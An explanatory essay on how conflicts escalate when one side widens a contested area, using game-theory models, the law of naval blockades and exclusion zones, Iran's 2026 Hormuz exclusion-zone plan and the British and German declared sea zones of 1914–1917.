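# Escalation after one side unilaterally widens a contested area

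## What it means to widen a contested area

In September 2026 Iran and the United States were fighting on and off over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf. American warships were blockading Iran's ports. On 6 September Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told state television that Iran would soon declare an "exclusion zone" of its own. It would run from the American blockade line to the strait and on into the Gulf, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran plans new exclusion zone near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). PortNews reported in *Iran plans exclusion zone outside Hormuz and sanctions threat for ships* that Iran would put ships that headed for the strait without its consent on a sanctions list, which Rezaei said could make it hard for them to get insurance. Oil prices rose the next day, though Ghania and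 Maher (2026), in *Iran says to announce new restricted zone in the Gulf in the coming days*, attributed the rise to that weekend's strikes on shipping.

Rivals already act against each other in certain places, with certain means and against certain targets, which together make up the contested area. One side widens this area when it extends it without the others' agreement. Rezaei's plan is an example. The other side then has to decide whether to respond. It may retaliate, accepting losses to punish the move, reverse it or discourage the next one. The two may also settle into attrition, in which each keeps taking losses and hopes the other gives up first, or the process may stop.

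A side can widen the targets or means of a conflict as well as its location. Shortly before Rezaei spoke, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American warships in waters where it had previously attacked commercial shipping. Germany widened the means of the First World War when it introduced poison gas. In commerce, a company widens its competition with a rival when it enters the market where the rival earns its money, and an AI developer can widen competition by introducing a new kind of system.

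How a side widens the area also matters. Rezaei's statement moved no ships and gave everyone else time to react before any rule took effect. A physical move can leave no such time. It may be a fait accompli, a gain taken before the rival can prevent it, that the rival must then accept or fight to undo. A product release combines the two, since it can be announced and take effect on the same day, but customers strongly influence how far the area widens.

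### When a widening is an escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by the American research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. Thresholds therefore depend on what the participants believe, and one side may not recognise the other's. In 1995, late in NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, American ships fired cruise missiles at an air-defence target. The planners had picked the missile for practical reasons, but Serb leaders saw its first use in the conflict as a major escalation. A conflict can also intensify greatly without appearing to cross a threshold. American submarines went from barely troubling Japan's merchant fleet to destroying the Japanese economy, and no single step looked like a change in the war.

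Strategists distinguish horizontal escalation, which spreads a conflict to new places or parties, from vertical escalation, which is the use of more force or more destructive means where the conflict already is. Fitzsimmons (2019), in *Horizontal Escalation*, also counted attacks on new types of target as vertical. So enlarging a war zone is horizontal escalation, and firing missiles at warships instead of tankers is vertical.

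A single act can both widen the area of a conflict and intensify it. In 1942, American bombers launched from an aircraft carrier hit Japan, bringing the war to a new place and a more sensitive target. A blockade of an enemy's home coast during a limited regional war takes the confrontation into new waters, puts the whole country's trade under pressure and may imply a larger war aim. RAND classed changes in a side's objectives or self-imposed restraints as a third type, political escalation, and judged that such a blockade could count as all three.

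RAND researchers doubted that the labels explain much on their own. But the direction of escalation does matter when a side chooses its response. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration considered threatening to answer a Soviet attack on Western Europe with attacks in Cuba or the Far East, where American forces were stronger. The idea failed because Moscow might care little about losses there if it was winning in Europe. Fitzsimmons found a related problem with similar options against Russia. Those painful enough to affect Russian decisions were at least as likely to provoke further escalation as to induce restraint.

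Whether the widening side meant to escalate matters more. In RAND's account, escalation is deliberate when a side knowingly crosses a threshold and expects to gain by it, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. The gain may be direct, or the act may serve mainly as a warning of worse to come. Deterrence prevents this kind of escalation by making a move look unlikely to succeed (denial) or likely to bring retaliation whose harm would outweigh the gain (punishment).

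Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but fails to foresee the effect on the other. In 1950 United Nations forces drove the North Korean army out of South Korea and kept going north. Washington considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to communicate its intention, but did so too subtly and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. Chinese troops then entered the war, which went on for two more years.

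In accidental escalation nobody in charge intended the act itself. A small force of German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940, the Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. (RAND's objection to the popular picture of an escalation "ladder" is that nobody can fall up one.)

Threats do little to prevent inadvertent or accidental escalation. A government that does not know where its rival's threshold lies needs to learn it, and better training and stricter procedures help keep bomber crews from getting lost. The remedies can also conflict, since reassurance that clears up a misunderstanding may look like reluctance to fight and so encourage deliberate escalation.

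### Limits that nobody negotiated

Nearly all wars stay within some limits. These limits are often tacit, meaning that rivals respect them without having agreed to them. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described tacit bargaining as a process in which adversaries watch and interpret each other's behaviour, each aware that the other is doing the same. He used this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980) to explain where limits form.

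Suppose an army is retreating towards a river. Its commander could halt in any field on the way, but his opponent would have no reason to expect him to stay there and would keep pushing. At the river, the opponent expects a stand. The commander knows this, and knows that if he gives up the river, there is no later place where anyone will expect him to hold. The attacker can push as far as the river without seeming to demand unlimited retreat. Schelling's point is that the line holds because each side expects the other to have noticed it, though the river may also be useful for defence.

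This explains why tacit limits tend to be crude. Germany and the Western Allies fought the Second World War without using gas against each other's troops. "No gas" needed no further rules, whereas "some gas" would have needed rules about how much, where and against whom, which enemies who were barely communicating could not have worked out. Similarly, the United States could show that its help to the French in Indochina was limited by sending equipment and no people. If it had sent a limited number of soldiers, everyone would have had to guess how many more might follow. Such a boundary only has to differ in kind from the alternatives, and need not be fair to both sides.

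A breach therefore moves the line and also removes a boundary from which each side could predict the other's next step. The other side has to ask where the advance will end, and there may be no other obvious place for it to stop. Schelling gave the example of a negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent. He can hold firm at 50, but if he drops to 49 his opponent will assume that he will keep conceding. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons, arguing that a government that accepts their use against one exceptional bridge will find it easier to justify a second target, and then a third. This is also why a side may accept a limited defeat rather than break a rule first, since it cannot be sure that the two sides will find a new rule in time to stop the conflict from widening.

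The other side's choice of where to reply can do similar damage. An attack in one locality at least sets a geographic limit, and a reply in the same place stays within it. If the reply comes somewhere else, the first side has to guess the new limits before making its next move.

A side can try to widen a contested area through steps that each bring it closer to its goal but are too small to trigger the response its opponent has threatened. The university lecture *Credible Commitments* calls this salami tactics. Its Cold War example is a Soviet decision to send "military advisors" to East Germany, a step far short of invading Western Europe.

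Schelling described where rivals might find limits, but he did not claim to know how often they find them. The Korean War suggests that both sides must not only notice a boundary but also attach roughly the same consequence to crossing it. Schelling thought that the 38th parallel, the old dividing line between North and South, had been a powerful focus for the eventual stalemate. Historians long assumed that China entered the war because UN forces approached the Yalu, the river on its border, but RAND cited later research in Chinese records which suggests that Beijing's threshold was the 38th parallel. If so, Washington crossed a conspicuous line without understanding what the crossing meant to China.

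### Blockades, exclusion zones and peacetime claims

Law can set some boundaries in advance. The usual reference for war at sea is the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), whose rules apply from the moment a party uses armed force. According to an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, legal and naval experts wrote the manual in a personal capacity, mostly to restate existing law. It does not bind states by itself, and Frostad (2018), in *Naval Blockade*, found its treatment of blockades not fully satisfactory.

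A blockade is a declared and enforced bar on ships of all nations entering or leaving an enemy's ports or coast. The Manual requires the blockading state to notify all belligerents and neutral states of the blockade's start, duration, location and extent, and of the period in which neutral ships may leave. The state must also declare and give notice of any later extension. To have legal force, a blockade must also be effective, which is a question of fact. The American military's claim that it had redirected 92 commercial ships and disabled three by 6 September 2026 is relevant evidence.

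The blockading state must treat the ships of all states alike, and it may not close neutral ports. It may capture a merchant ship that it reasonably believes is running the blockade, but it may attack the ship only if it clearly resists capture after a warning. The Manual also prohibits a blockade whose sole purpose is to starve civilians, or whose expected harm to them is excessive relative to the military advantage.

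An exclusion zone is a type of declared zone, which is an area where a state announces that others will face restrictions or attack. Under the Manual, a state may declare an exclusion zone only as an exceptional measure. It must publish the zone's start, duration, location, extent and restrictions, and make the zone no larger or longer-lasting than military necessity and proportionality strictly require. It must also have regard to neutral rights, which in many cases include safe passage.

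None of this permits the state to attack everything inside the zone. The same body of law applies inside and outside it, so a neutral tanker in the zone keeps the protection it would have elsewhere. A warship may attack the tanker for its conduct, such as taking part in hostilities, sailing under enemy convoy, or carrying contraband and refusing to stop after a warning, but not merely for being in the zone. Even an enemy merchant ship may be attacked only if it has become a military objective, for instance by carrying troops. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noted that exclusion zones nevertheless caused problems in the Falklands war of 1982.

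By this standard, Rezaei's announcement was incomplete. He gave few details, and the zone was to begin at a blockade line, but it was unclear where Iran understood that line to be. The penalty he named was economic and fell well short of an attack.

If a state announces in peacetime that others need its permission to cross a stretch of sea, it does not gain the Manual's rights of search and capture, which belong to belligerents. The ordinary law of the sea applies instead, and the United Nations convention of 1982 does not allow a state to subject the high seas to its sovereignty. This matters for escalation because seizing a ship in peacetime may be the first use of force, whereas a blockading navy that seizes one is doing what it said it would do in a war that already exists.

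### Players, payoffs and credible threats

Game theory describes these situations in terms of players, the moves open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. In Schelling's account, a game is one of strategy when each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Contests over widening an area are rarely zero-sum (where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss), because both sides can end up worse off.

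Take an invented example. A can widen or hold back, and B sees the move before it chooses whether to accept or answer. The payoffs are:

| What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | 0 |
| A widens, B accepts | 2 | −1 |
| A widens, B answers | −3 | −2 |

B wants A to believe that it will answer if A widens the contested area. But once A has done so, B gets −2 from answering and −1 from accepting, so B accepts. A can predict this, so B's threat is not credible and A widens the area. Now suppose B expects acceptance to invite further steps, which lowers its payoff from accepting to −3. Answering is now better for B, and if A knows this, it does not widen the area.

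An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. In the first version of the game, "A widens, B accepts" is an equilibrium. "A holds back, B would answer" is also one, because B never has to act on its plan. Modellers usually rule out equilibria like the second by requiring every plan to be the player's best choice at each point the game could reach. Some real threats are easier to believe than others. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that no one thought Churchill had to calculate before he promised to fight on the beaches, while going to war with Germany over Poland was a matter of policy. Threats of the second kind may take work to make believable.

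The same notation can describe companies. RAND noted that escalation occurs in trade disputes as well as wars, and Schelling suggested that his reasoning about limits held for restrained competition in every field. AI companies, however, cannot lawfully use force against each other. A developer can cut its prices, copy a rival's product or refuse to supply it, within what courts and regulators allow, but it has no right to seize a competitor's goods or close a market by decree. The effects on third parties also differ. Neutral shipowners lose when a navy closes a sea lane, whereas customers often gain when a company enters its rival's market. A comparison between AI companies and states can therefore cover only incentives: what a side expects to gain by widening, what its rival would lose by responding, and how soon the rival could respond.

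## How a rival decides whether to answer

The two-move game ended when B answered. In a real dispute, A can then give up what it has taken or fight to keep it. B's decision depends heavily on which it expects A to do.

### A game with three moves

The numbers in this illustration are again invented. A first chooses whether to widen the contested area. If it does, B accepts or answers, and if B answers, A withdraws or persists. If B accepts the widening, A gains 10 and B loses 10. If A withdraws, it loses 2, perhaps in wasted preparation and embarrassment, and B loses 1 for the trouble of answering. If A persists, the two enter a contest that A has an even chance of winning, and each loses 8 whatever the outcome. On average, A then gets half of 10, minus 8, or −3, and B gets half of −10, minus 8, or −13.

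| What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | 0 |
| A widens, B accepts | 10 | −10 |
| A widens, B answers, A withdraws | −2 | −1 |
| A widens, B answers, A persists | −3 | −13 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, starting from the last choice and working towards the first. At the last choice, A would withdraw because it would rather lose 2 than 3. B can work this out, and would answer because it would then lose 1 instead of 10. A can work that out too, so it holds back, and B never has to carry out its threat.

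Now suppose that withdrawing would leave A with −4, because its leaders have promised their public not to back down. A would persist, since −3 is better than −4. B can expect −13 if it answers and gets −10 if it accepts, so it accepts and A gets 10. A has done better by making its own retreat more painful. Any withdrawal payoff below −3 would have the same effect.

The third version keeps A's loss from withdrawing at 4 but raises B's stake to 20, because B expects acceptance to set a precedent for further losses. B now gets −20 if it accepts and −18 if it answers (half of −20, minus 8), so it answers even though it knows A will persist. If A knows B's stake, it holds back, because it would get −3 from widening the area and 0 from holding back.

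A general rule follows. Let V be B's stake, c its cost of a contest, and p the chance that A wins. Accepting costs B the whole of V. Answering an A that is determined to persist costs pV + c on average. B therefore does better by answering when pV + c is less than V, or

(1 − p)V > c.

The left side is the part of its stake that B can expect to save by fighting. With even odds and a contest cost of 8, B answers if its stake is above 16. This rule applies only when A is determined. If B expects A to withdraw, B answers whenever its stake exceeds the small cost of answering.

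With full information, none of the three versions ends in a contest. One does occur if A believes that B's stake is 10 when it is really 20. A widens, expecting to gain 10. B answers, and A discovers its mistake. By then, withdrawing would leave A with −4 and persisting with −3, so it persists. A ends up with −3 and B with −18, when both could have had 0.

This can happen even when A judges the odds correctly. If A knows that B's stake is either 10 or 20 and puts the chance of 20 at q, its average gain from widening is 10(1 − q) − 3q, which is positive when q is below 10/13, or about 77 per cent. So A may widen even if it thinks B is more likely than not to fight. B can gamble too. If its stake is 10 and it cannot tell whether A would withdraw, it does better by answering if it puts the chance that A will persist below 75 per cent.

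### Why B cannot simply tell A what is at stake

The contest in the third version looks even stranger if A can take part of the area. Suppose A takes four-fifths of it, and each side's gain or loss shrinks in proportion. A gets 8, compared with −3 from a contest, and B loses 16, compared with the 18 it would expect to lose by fighting. Both sides would prefer this, or any other share up to nine-tenths, to a contest.

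Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made the question of why rational states fight central to the study of war. Fighting is risky and costly, so under very broad conditions there are settlements that both sides would prefer to it. Explaining war between rational states therefore requires identifying what stops them from reaching one, and Fearon found essentially two such mechanisms.

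The first is private information. Each side knows more than its rival about its own capabilities and resolve (how much loss it will accept before giving way), and has a reason to misrepresent them. In the game, a B with a stake of 20 would like to tell A so. But a B with a stake of 10 would say the same thing, because if A believed it, A would hold back and B would save 10. A therefore has little reason to believe the claim.

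B can show that it has a high stake more convincingly by acting than by talking, if a low-stake B would lose more from the same act than it would gain from being believed. Being taken for a high-stake rival is worth 10 to the low-stake B and 18 to the high-stake B, the expected loss from the contest it avoids. If mobilising troops lowered B's payoff by, say, 12, only the high-stake B would gain by doing it, so A could tell the two apart. The high-stake B would still be 12 worse off than if A had been able to see its stake from the start.

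Fearon's second mechanism is a commitment problem, which arises when a side cannot credibly promise to keep to a settlement. This matters most when the disputed object would strengthen whoever holds it. Fearon later built a model of this in which one state repeatedly sets the division of territory and the other must accept it or go to war. The territory each state holds affects its chance of winning a later war.

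Suppose the area A wants is worth 10 to B, and B loses 8 by fighting, whatever the outcome. At even odds, B would not fight for the area alone, because fighting would save it only 5 on average. But suppose A could also use the area as a base, which would raise A's chance of winning a later contest, over something worth 20 to B, from 0.5 to 0.8. B would have fought that contest at even odds, but at the new odds fighting would save it only 4 on average, so it would give up the 20 as well. Letting A take the area therefore means losing 30 in total. If a fight now at even odds would settle both matters, B can expect to lose 15 plus the 8 from fighting, or 23, so it fights.

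A could promise to stop after the first gain, but B knows that A would have no reason to keep the promise once it had the base. The two can sometimes avoid this problem by bargaining over the source of the advantage, for instance by agreeing that nobody will station troops in the disputed area.

### Fighting to impress the next challenger

B's stake of 20 in the third version came partly from precedent. Economists have long asked whether it is rational to give precedent that much weight. Reinhard Selten posed the question in 1978 using the example of a chain store that has branches in twenty towns and faces one possible competitor in each, one after another. When a competitor enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few entrants to frighten off the rest.

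Backward induction leads to the opposite conclusion. In the twentieth town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would not affect what happens in the twentieth, and the chain shares the nineteenth market too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights. Selten called this a paradox because he found the argument logically sound but did not expect a sensible manager to follow it.

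In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed how little it takes to restore the obvious answer. Suppose the competitors think there is a small chance that this chain always fights, whatever it costs. An ordinary chain can then profit by behaving like one that always fights, because each price war keeps the doubt alive. Competitors stay out until few towns remain, when the reputation is no longer worth protecting. So reputation can justify an answer if others are unsure what B is like and B still has enough of them to face. (Models of repeated competition between firms also make today's answer affect tomorrow's behaviour.)

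The third version of the game assumed that B would suffer the bad precedent if it fought and lost, but future challengers may care only about whether B fights. If so, B loses its original 10 plus another 8 from the contest when it fights and loses, a total of 18, compared with a loss of 20 if it accepts. B should then answer even if it is certain to lose. A state could therefore rationally fight a hopeless battle for a place of little value. This requires later challengers to see their own case as similar, however, and B cannot make them do so.

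### Taking a little at a time

The rule also shows how small steps work. Suppose B would lose 20 from a widening, and A splits it into four steps of 5 each. B would still lose 8 by contesting any one step, but would save only 2.5 on average. If B considers each step alone, it therefore accepts all four and loses the full 20.

B does better if it looks ahead, provided it is sure that A is determined to take all four steps and that one contest would settle all the steps still to come. At the first step B has 20 to lose, and half of that is more than 8, so it answers. By the second step it has only 15 left to lose, and half of that is 7.5, so it no longer answers. The first step is therefore the only one worth fighting over, though it looks no more serious than the others. In practice B does not know how many steps A has planned, and if it expects only three, it never fights.

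A fait accompli poses a different problem for B, because A already holds the gain when B chooses how to respond. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on how states expand without starting a major war, notes that some physical changes cannot be undone without a direct military confrontation. The defender then knows that trying to reverse them would do it more harm than giving in, and that it would be responsible for the resulting war. The political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing likewise observed that the former defender becomes the potential challenger.

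In the game, digging in can be enough to reverse B's decision. Suppose that in the third version, where the stake is 20, A digs in before B can respond, and this raises A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7. B's expected loss from answering is now 22 (0.7 × 20, plus 8 for the fight itself), so B gives up the 20 instead. B would now fight only for a stake above about 27, up from 16. A long response lag (the time before B can first answer) helps A because it gives A time to dig in.

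A model of the military fait accompli, published by the political scientist Ahmer Tarar in 2016, offers one explanation of why a side might take something without first trying to bargain for it. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, described Tarar's argument as tracing the tactic to a commitment problem. A bargain depends on the other side's willingness to honour it later, whereas a side that has seized an area already holds it.

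A fait accompli need not be a small step or come with a threat, according to the same article. Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser, for example, nationalised the Suez Canal all at once in 1956 and demanded nothing beforehand.

### How often seizures lead to war

Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, illustrated the fait accompli with an armed robber and a man holding his wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take the wallet, threaten to shoot unless he hands it over, or grab it and bet that the man will not attack him to get it back. The third option is the fait accompli. It suits only limited aims, because the larger the loss, the more likely the victim is to fight.

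To find out how common this is, Altman collected every "land grab" since 1918, meaning a seizure of part of another state's territory, and compared these with territory that states had handed over under a public threat. He left out attempts to conquer whole states, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. His article *By fait accompli, not coercion* counted 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reported from the same study that only 13 public threats had produced a transfer of territory in that period. From 1945 onwards, it reported 82 land grabs and 2 successful threats.

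Of the 112 entries, 28 are immediate attempts by the victim to take the land back. That leaves 84 separate cases, a third of which met such an attempt. An attempt to retake a border post may still fall well short of war. Altman wrote that only a minority of land grabs start wars and that even fewer lead to intense wars of attrition.

Altman counted 28 separate island seizures since 1918, or 36 including repeat seizures of the same islands. One of the 28 led to war, when Argentina took the Falklands in 1982, mistakenly believing that Britain would accept it. No third party fired a shot to defend the victim in any of the 28 cases.

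The low figure understates the risk of seizing an island picked at random, because states look for places where, in the terms of the game, B's stake is too low to justify a contest. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that they increasingly choose land with few people and no garrison. The data also leave out seizures that states considered but abandoned because they expected a fight. The figure therefore shows that challengers usually judge their victims correctly, but it does not show that victims rarely fight.

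States that seize territory sometimes misjudge how a rival will respond. Altman's more recent book, which covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, traces many of the wars since 1945 to faits accomplis that went wrong, according to the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College. This is compatible with the low figure for islands, because a few miscalculations can account for a good share of the wars if seizures are common and other causes of war are rare.

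The game treats B's stake as most important and leaves A's reasons for gambling, represented by a gain of 10, largely unexplained. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argued that the material or ethnic value of disputed land largely fails to explain the seizures since 1945. They thought that people more often seize territory to be seen seizing it, and that the career incentives of military officers are often a root cause.

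*Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means* also considers domestic politics, using a formal model in which leaders fear being overthrown. When that fear is high and information is poor, they seize land at a greater risk of escalation than they should. The paper's statistical tests link domestic turbulence to land grabs. If this is right, B can estimate A's national interest perfectly and still misjudge what A will do, because the leader's payoff differs from the country's.

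B has more choices than the game allows. *South China Sea*, a National Interest article on deterring seizures there, pointed out that a state can wait for a better moment to recover what it has lost. The article argued that whether a state should act at once or wait depends on how valuable the territory is and how visible the seizure was. Altman added that if China seized only the largest of the disputed Senkaku islands, Japan might respond with its own fait accompli by occupying the smaller ones that were still empty.

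Altman thought the best way to deter a seizure was often a tripwire, a small force that could not win a battle but that an attacker would have to fight. His example is the Western garrisons in Berlin during the Cold War. In the game, a tripwire raises B's stake, because accepting the loss also means accepting an attack on its soldiers. But placing one can itself be a provocation, and even a fait accompli.

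### Does a firm answer end the matter?

B's answer shows A that B is willing to fight, but it may also change what A wants. In 1976, the political scientist Robert Jervis set out the two main views of this effect, the deterrence model and the spiral model, which lead to opposite advice. *What Is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) tested both models on a century of crises.

In the deterrence model, A widens the contested area because it sees an opportunity. The conflict escalates when B fails to make its threat believable, or when A misreads B's strength or resolve. If B answers firmly, A learns that the gain will be hard to secure and backs down. If B accepts the change, A sees weakness and asks for more. "Why De-escalation Is Bad Policy" (Strategic Studies Quarterly, 2019) takes this side. It opens with cases of American restraint, such as the response to North Korea's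 capture of the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968.

In the spiral model, A is afraid and may have widened the contested area to protect itself. It takes B's firm answer as proof that B is dangerous and responds more forcefully. B knows its own answer was defensive, so it takes A's response as proof of aggression. The two can end up in a war that neither wanted, whereas accommodation by B would have calmed A.

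The first version of the game can represent either view. In it, A would lose 2 by withdrawing and 3 by persisting, so B answers, expecting A to withdraw. But if A takes the answer to mean that B will attack whatever A does, withdrawing looks like giving up ground A will soon need, a loss of, say, 6. A then persists, and B gets −13 instead of the −1 it expected. Much therefore depends on whether A acts from greed or fear, and B usually has to answer before it can be sure which. Even experienced people can miss the change while it is happening. RAND's study of escalation began after a 2004 US Air Force war game in which events ran out of control, surprising both the players and the staff running it.

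Douglass and colleagues used narratives of 475 international crises since 1918. Expert readers and a language model turned the sentences into a sequence of events, recording who did what to whom. The researchers kept the details that at least two experts, or one expert and the model, agreed on. This gave them 15,487 observations across 7,126 steps, where a step is a sentence that describes at least one event. A typical crisis had 13 steps, and the longest had 68.

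The researchers asked which acts were followed by many more steps in a crisis and which by few, rather than deciding in advance which acts were escalatory. They trained a statistical model to predict the number of steps left from how recently each of 140 kinds of behaviour or detail had occurred. They tested it only on crises excluded from its training data, then measured how much each behaviour had raised or lowered the predictions.

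The results fitted neither of Jervis's models well. Signals of resolve, such as ultimatums, mobilisations and weapons tests, tended to come before longer crises, which counts against the deterrence model. But fighting tended to come before shorter crises, whereas a simple spiral, in which violence leads to more violence, should have produced longer ones. Retreats, surrenders, large gains of territory, mediation and unconditional offers also tended to come before shorter crises. New military alliances were the strongest predictor of a longer crisis.

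The researchers thought that bargaining theories like Fearon's explained this pattern best. A battle gives both sides information about who would win if they continued. In the third version of the game, suppose that A believes it has an even chance until an early clash shows that its real chance is one in five. Persisting is now worth 2 minus 8, or −6, and A withdraws at a cost of 4. A new alliance has the opposite effect, because it makes the odds harder to judge. (The results are less clear about third parties. The paper lists their entry into a war among the signs of a longer crisis, but later among the shocks that may end one quickly.)

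These results do not justify starting a battle. Douglass and colleagues stressed that they had found correlations, and that mediation, for example, may arrive when a crisis is already ending. They also measured length in sentences, so a crisis that ends quickly because one side conquers the other counts as short, even though it may have escalated a great deal by RAND's definition, which is based on intensity and scope.

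The choice of cases also biases the evidence against the deterrence model. When a threat succeeds completely, as in the first version of the game, A never moves and there may be no crisis to record. Douglass and colleagues accepted that deterrence might work before a crisis began, but they found little evidence that states already in a crisis backed down because an adversary had escalated. More often, each side escalated or eased off when its rival did.

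## Retaliation by declared zone in the North Sea, 1914 to 1917

Between November 1914 and February 1917, Britain and Germany each declared large areas of sea dangerous to shipping, and each said it was responding to the other's conduct. Neutral countries suffered from the start because their ships carried much of the trade the two sides wanted to stop. The United States, the most powerful neutral, twice made Germany back down and then went to war with it.

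### Mines and the military area

German ships began mining the North Sea as soon as the war started. On 11 August 1914 the British embassy in Washington warned that Britain might do the same in self-defence, according to State Department documents in *Papers relating to maritime danger zones*. In November the British prime minister, H. H. Asquith, told Parliament that the navy had waited two months before mining the southern North Sea to guard the Channel. He said the Germans had mined the main route from America to Liverpool in late October. He reasoned that only a merchant ship under a neutral flag could have laid those mines, which made every neutral merchant ship a suspect. Britain had therefore declared the whole North Sea a military area, which Asquith called "the only possible means of protection" (Hansard, 1914).

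Ships crossing the area now had to keep to a narrow passage under strict supervision. They had little time to prepare, since the newspapers carried the announcement on a Tuesday and the rules took effect that Thursday, as The Spectator (1914) noted. Page (1914), the American ambassador in London, reported that Britain also refused to tell the American government where the British mines lay. A neutral captain who wanted safe passage therefore had to go where the British navy could inspect his ship. Asquith considered the inconvenience and delay small and worth accepting, though much of the burden fell on neutral shipowners.

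German mines gave Britain a justification for controls on this traffic that also served an older plan. Osborne (2014), in *Naval Warfare*, traced the blockade to a 1908 plan to cut off Germany's overseas trade, including contraband (goods of military value) that reached it through neutral neighbours. By 1914 the planners had settled on a distant blockade, in which cruisers would patrol the entrances to the North Sea rather than the German coast.

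### The German war zone and the British reply

In *German Declaration of Naval Blockade of Britain, 4 February 1915*, Hugo von Pohl (1915), chief of the German naval staff, proclaimed the waters around Britain and Ireland a war region. From 18 February Germany would destroy every enemy merchant ship it found there, and would not always be able to warn the people on board. Neutral ships would be in danger too, partly because British ships were flying neutral flags. Pohl left open a route north of the Shetland Islands and a strip of sea along the Dutch coast.

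The United States replied, in a note reprinted in Teaching American History's *Strict Accountability*, that it had never consented to any belligerent's restraints on neutral trade and would hold Germany to account for American losses. Germany's foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, answered on 16 February in a message that the American ambassador in Berlin, James Gerard, cabled home. Jagow called the zone self-defence against a British attempt to starve German civilians. Neutrals had put up with that attempt, he argued, while American manufacturers sold arms to Germany's enemies, so they should show Germany the same tolerance. If Washington could get food and raw materials through to Germany, his government would "gladly draw the necessary conclusions".

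That offer makes the zone look like retaliation meant to reverse the British measures. But Jagow also wrote that Germany would use every means it had to stop war material from reaching Britain, and a British concession on food would not have helped Germany do that.

According to Abbatiello (2016), in *Atlantic U-boat Campaign*, Germany had about thirty submarines ready for operations, and they sank roughly two ships a day at first. Crew members and passengers died as a result of this widening of the contested area.

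On 11 March 1915 Britain responded with an order in council, a decree that did not need a vote in Parliament. Britain cited the German zone as justification and set out to stop all goods going to or from Germany, including those travelling through neutral ports. Until then it had claimed the right to stop only contraband. A court could return or buy cargoes that were not contraband, so neutral traders lost time, markets and sometimes money.

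The order changed less at sea than its wording suggests. Osborne found that German merchant ships had virtually stopped trading, but neutral neighbours kept supplying Germany, and its war effort was largely unaffected in 1914 and 1915. The blockade tightened only after Britain created a Ministry of Blockade in early 1916, whose measures included limits on neutral countries' imports. German civilians then suffered increasingly from the blockade.

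Washington also protested against these measures. In December 1914 it had complained about British seizures (Office of the Historian, *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States*), and on 5 November 1915 it sent another formal note (reprinted in *Nelson's history of the war*). But Gay (2026) judges in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats*, a collection of documents on the German decisions, that Washington never seriously challenged the blockade.

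### Why submarines made the zone harsher

The American response differed partly because the navies' ships had different capabilities. Under the prize rules, the accepted law for capturing merchant ships, a warship had to stop and search an unarmed merchant ship. Before sinking it, the captain had to ensure the crew's safety, either by taking them aboard his own ship or by putting them in lifeboats close to land. He could instead send some of his sailors to take the captured ship into port.

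A cruiser could do all this at little risk because it had armour and heavy guns. A submarine on the surface was vulnerable to gunfire and ramming, and it had no room for prisoners and normally no sailors to spare for crewing a captured ship. A British cruiser could therefore enforce a ban by sending a suspicious ship to port for inspection, while a submarine captain often had to choose between letting the ship go and sinking it.

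British countermeasures made this choice worse. Some merchant ships carried guns and had orders to resist, and the navy sent out Q-ships, armed vessels disguised as unarmed merchant ships, which opened fire when a submarine surfaced to inspect them. Jagow had already argued in February 1915 that false flags and armed merchant ships would make searches impossible in most cases. Each precaution made sense for British crews but gave German captains another reason to fire without warning. This endangered neutral crews further, because a captain looking through a periscope could not be sure who they were.

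### Two retreats under American pressure

On 7 May 1915 a German submarine sank the British liner *Lusitania* off Ireland, killing 1,198 people, including 128 Americans. The United States protested. Germany replied, correctly, that the ship had been carrying contraband, and made no public concession.

In August another submarine sank the liner *Arabic*, and three Americans died. This time Washington threatened to break off diplomatic relations, and Germany announced in the *Arabic* pledge that it would no longer attack passenger liners. In September Germany ended the first unrestricted campaign, moved its main effort to the Mediterranean and confined its submarines in northern waters to the North Sea, where they followed the prize rules.

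The pledge did not cover other merchant ships, and the navy soon wanted a new campaign against them. On 10 February 1916 Germany announced that it would treat armed merchant ships as belligerents (Office of the Historian, *German memorandum of February 10, 1916*, 1916). The campaign began around the start of March with 52 submarines. In two months Germany sank 143 ships and lost four submarines.

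It ended after a submarine torpedoed the *Sussex*, a cross-Channel steamer, on 24 March. Abbatiello writes that three Americans were hurt, while Osborne writes that Americans died. President Woodrow Wilson threatened to break off relations, and on 24 April the German government ordered the navy back to the prize rules. In a formal note on 4 May, Germany promised that its submarines would not sink merchant ships without first giving warning and saving lives, unless the ships tried to escape or resist. This became known as the *Sussex* pledge. Germany reserved the right to reconsider if the United States failed to make Britain obey the law as well. Wilson's government accepted the promise but rejected the condition.

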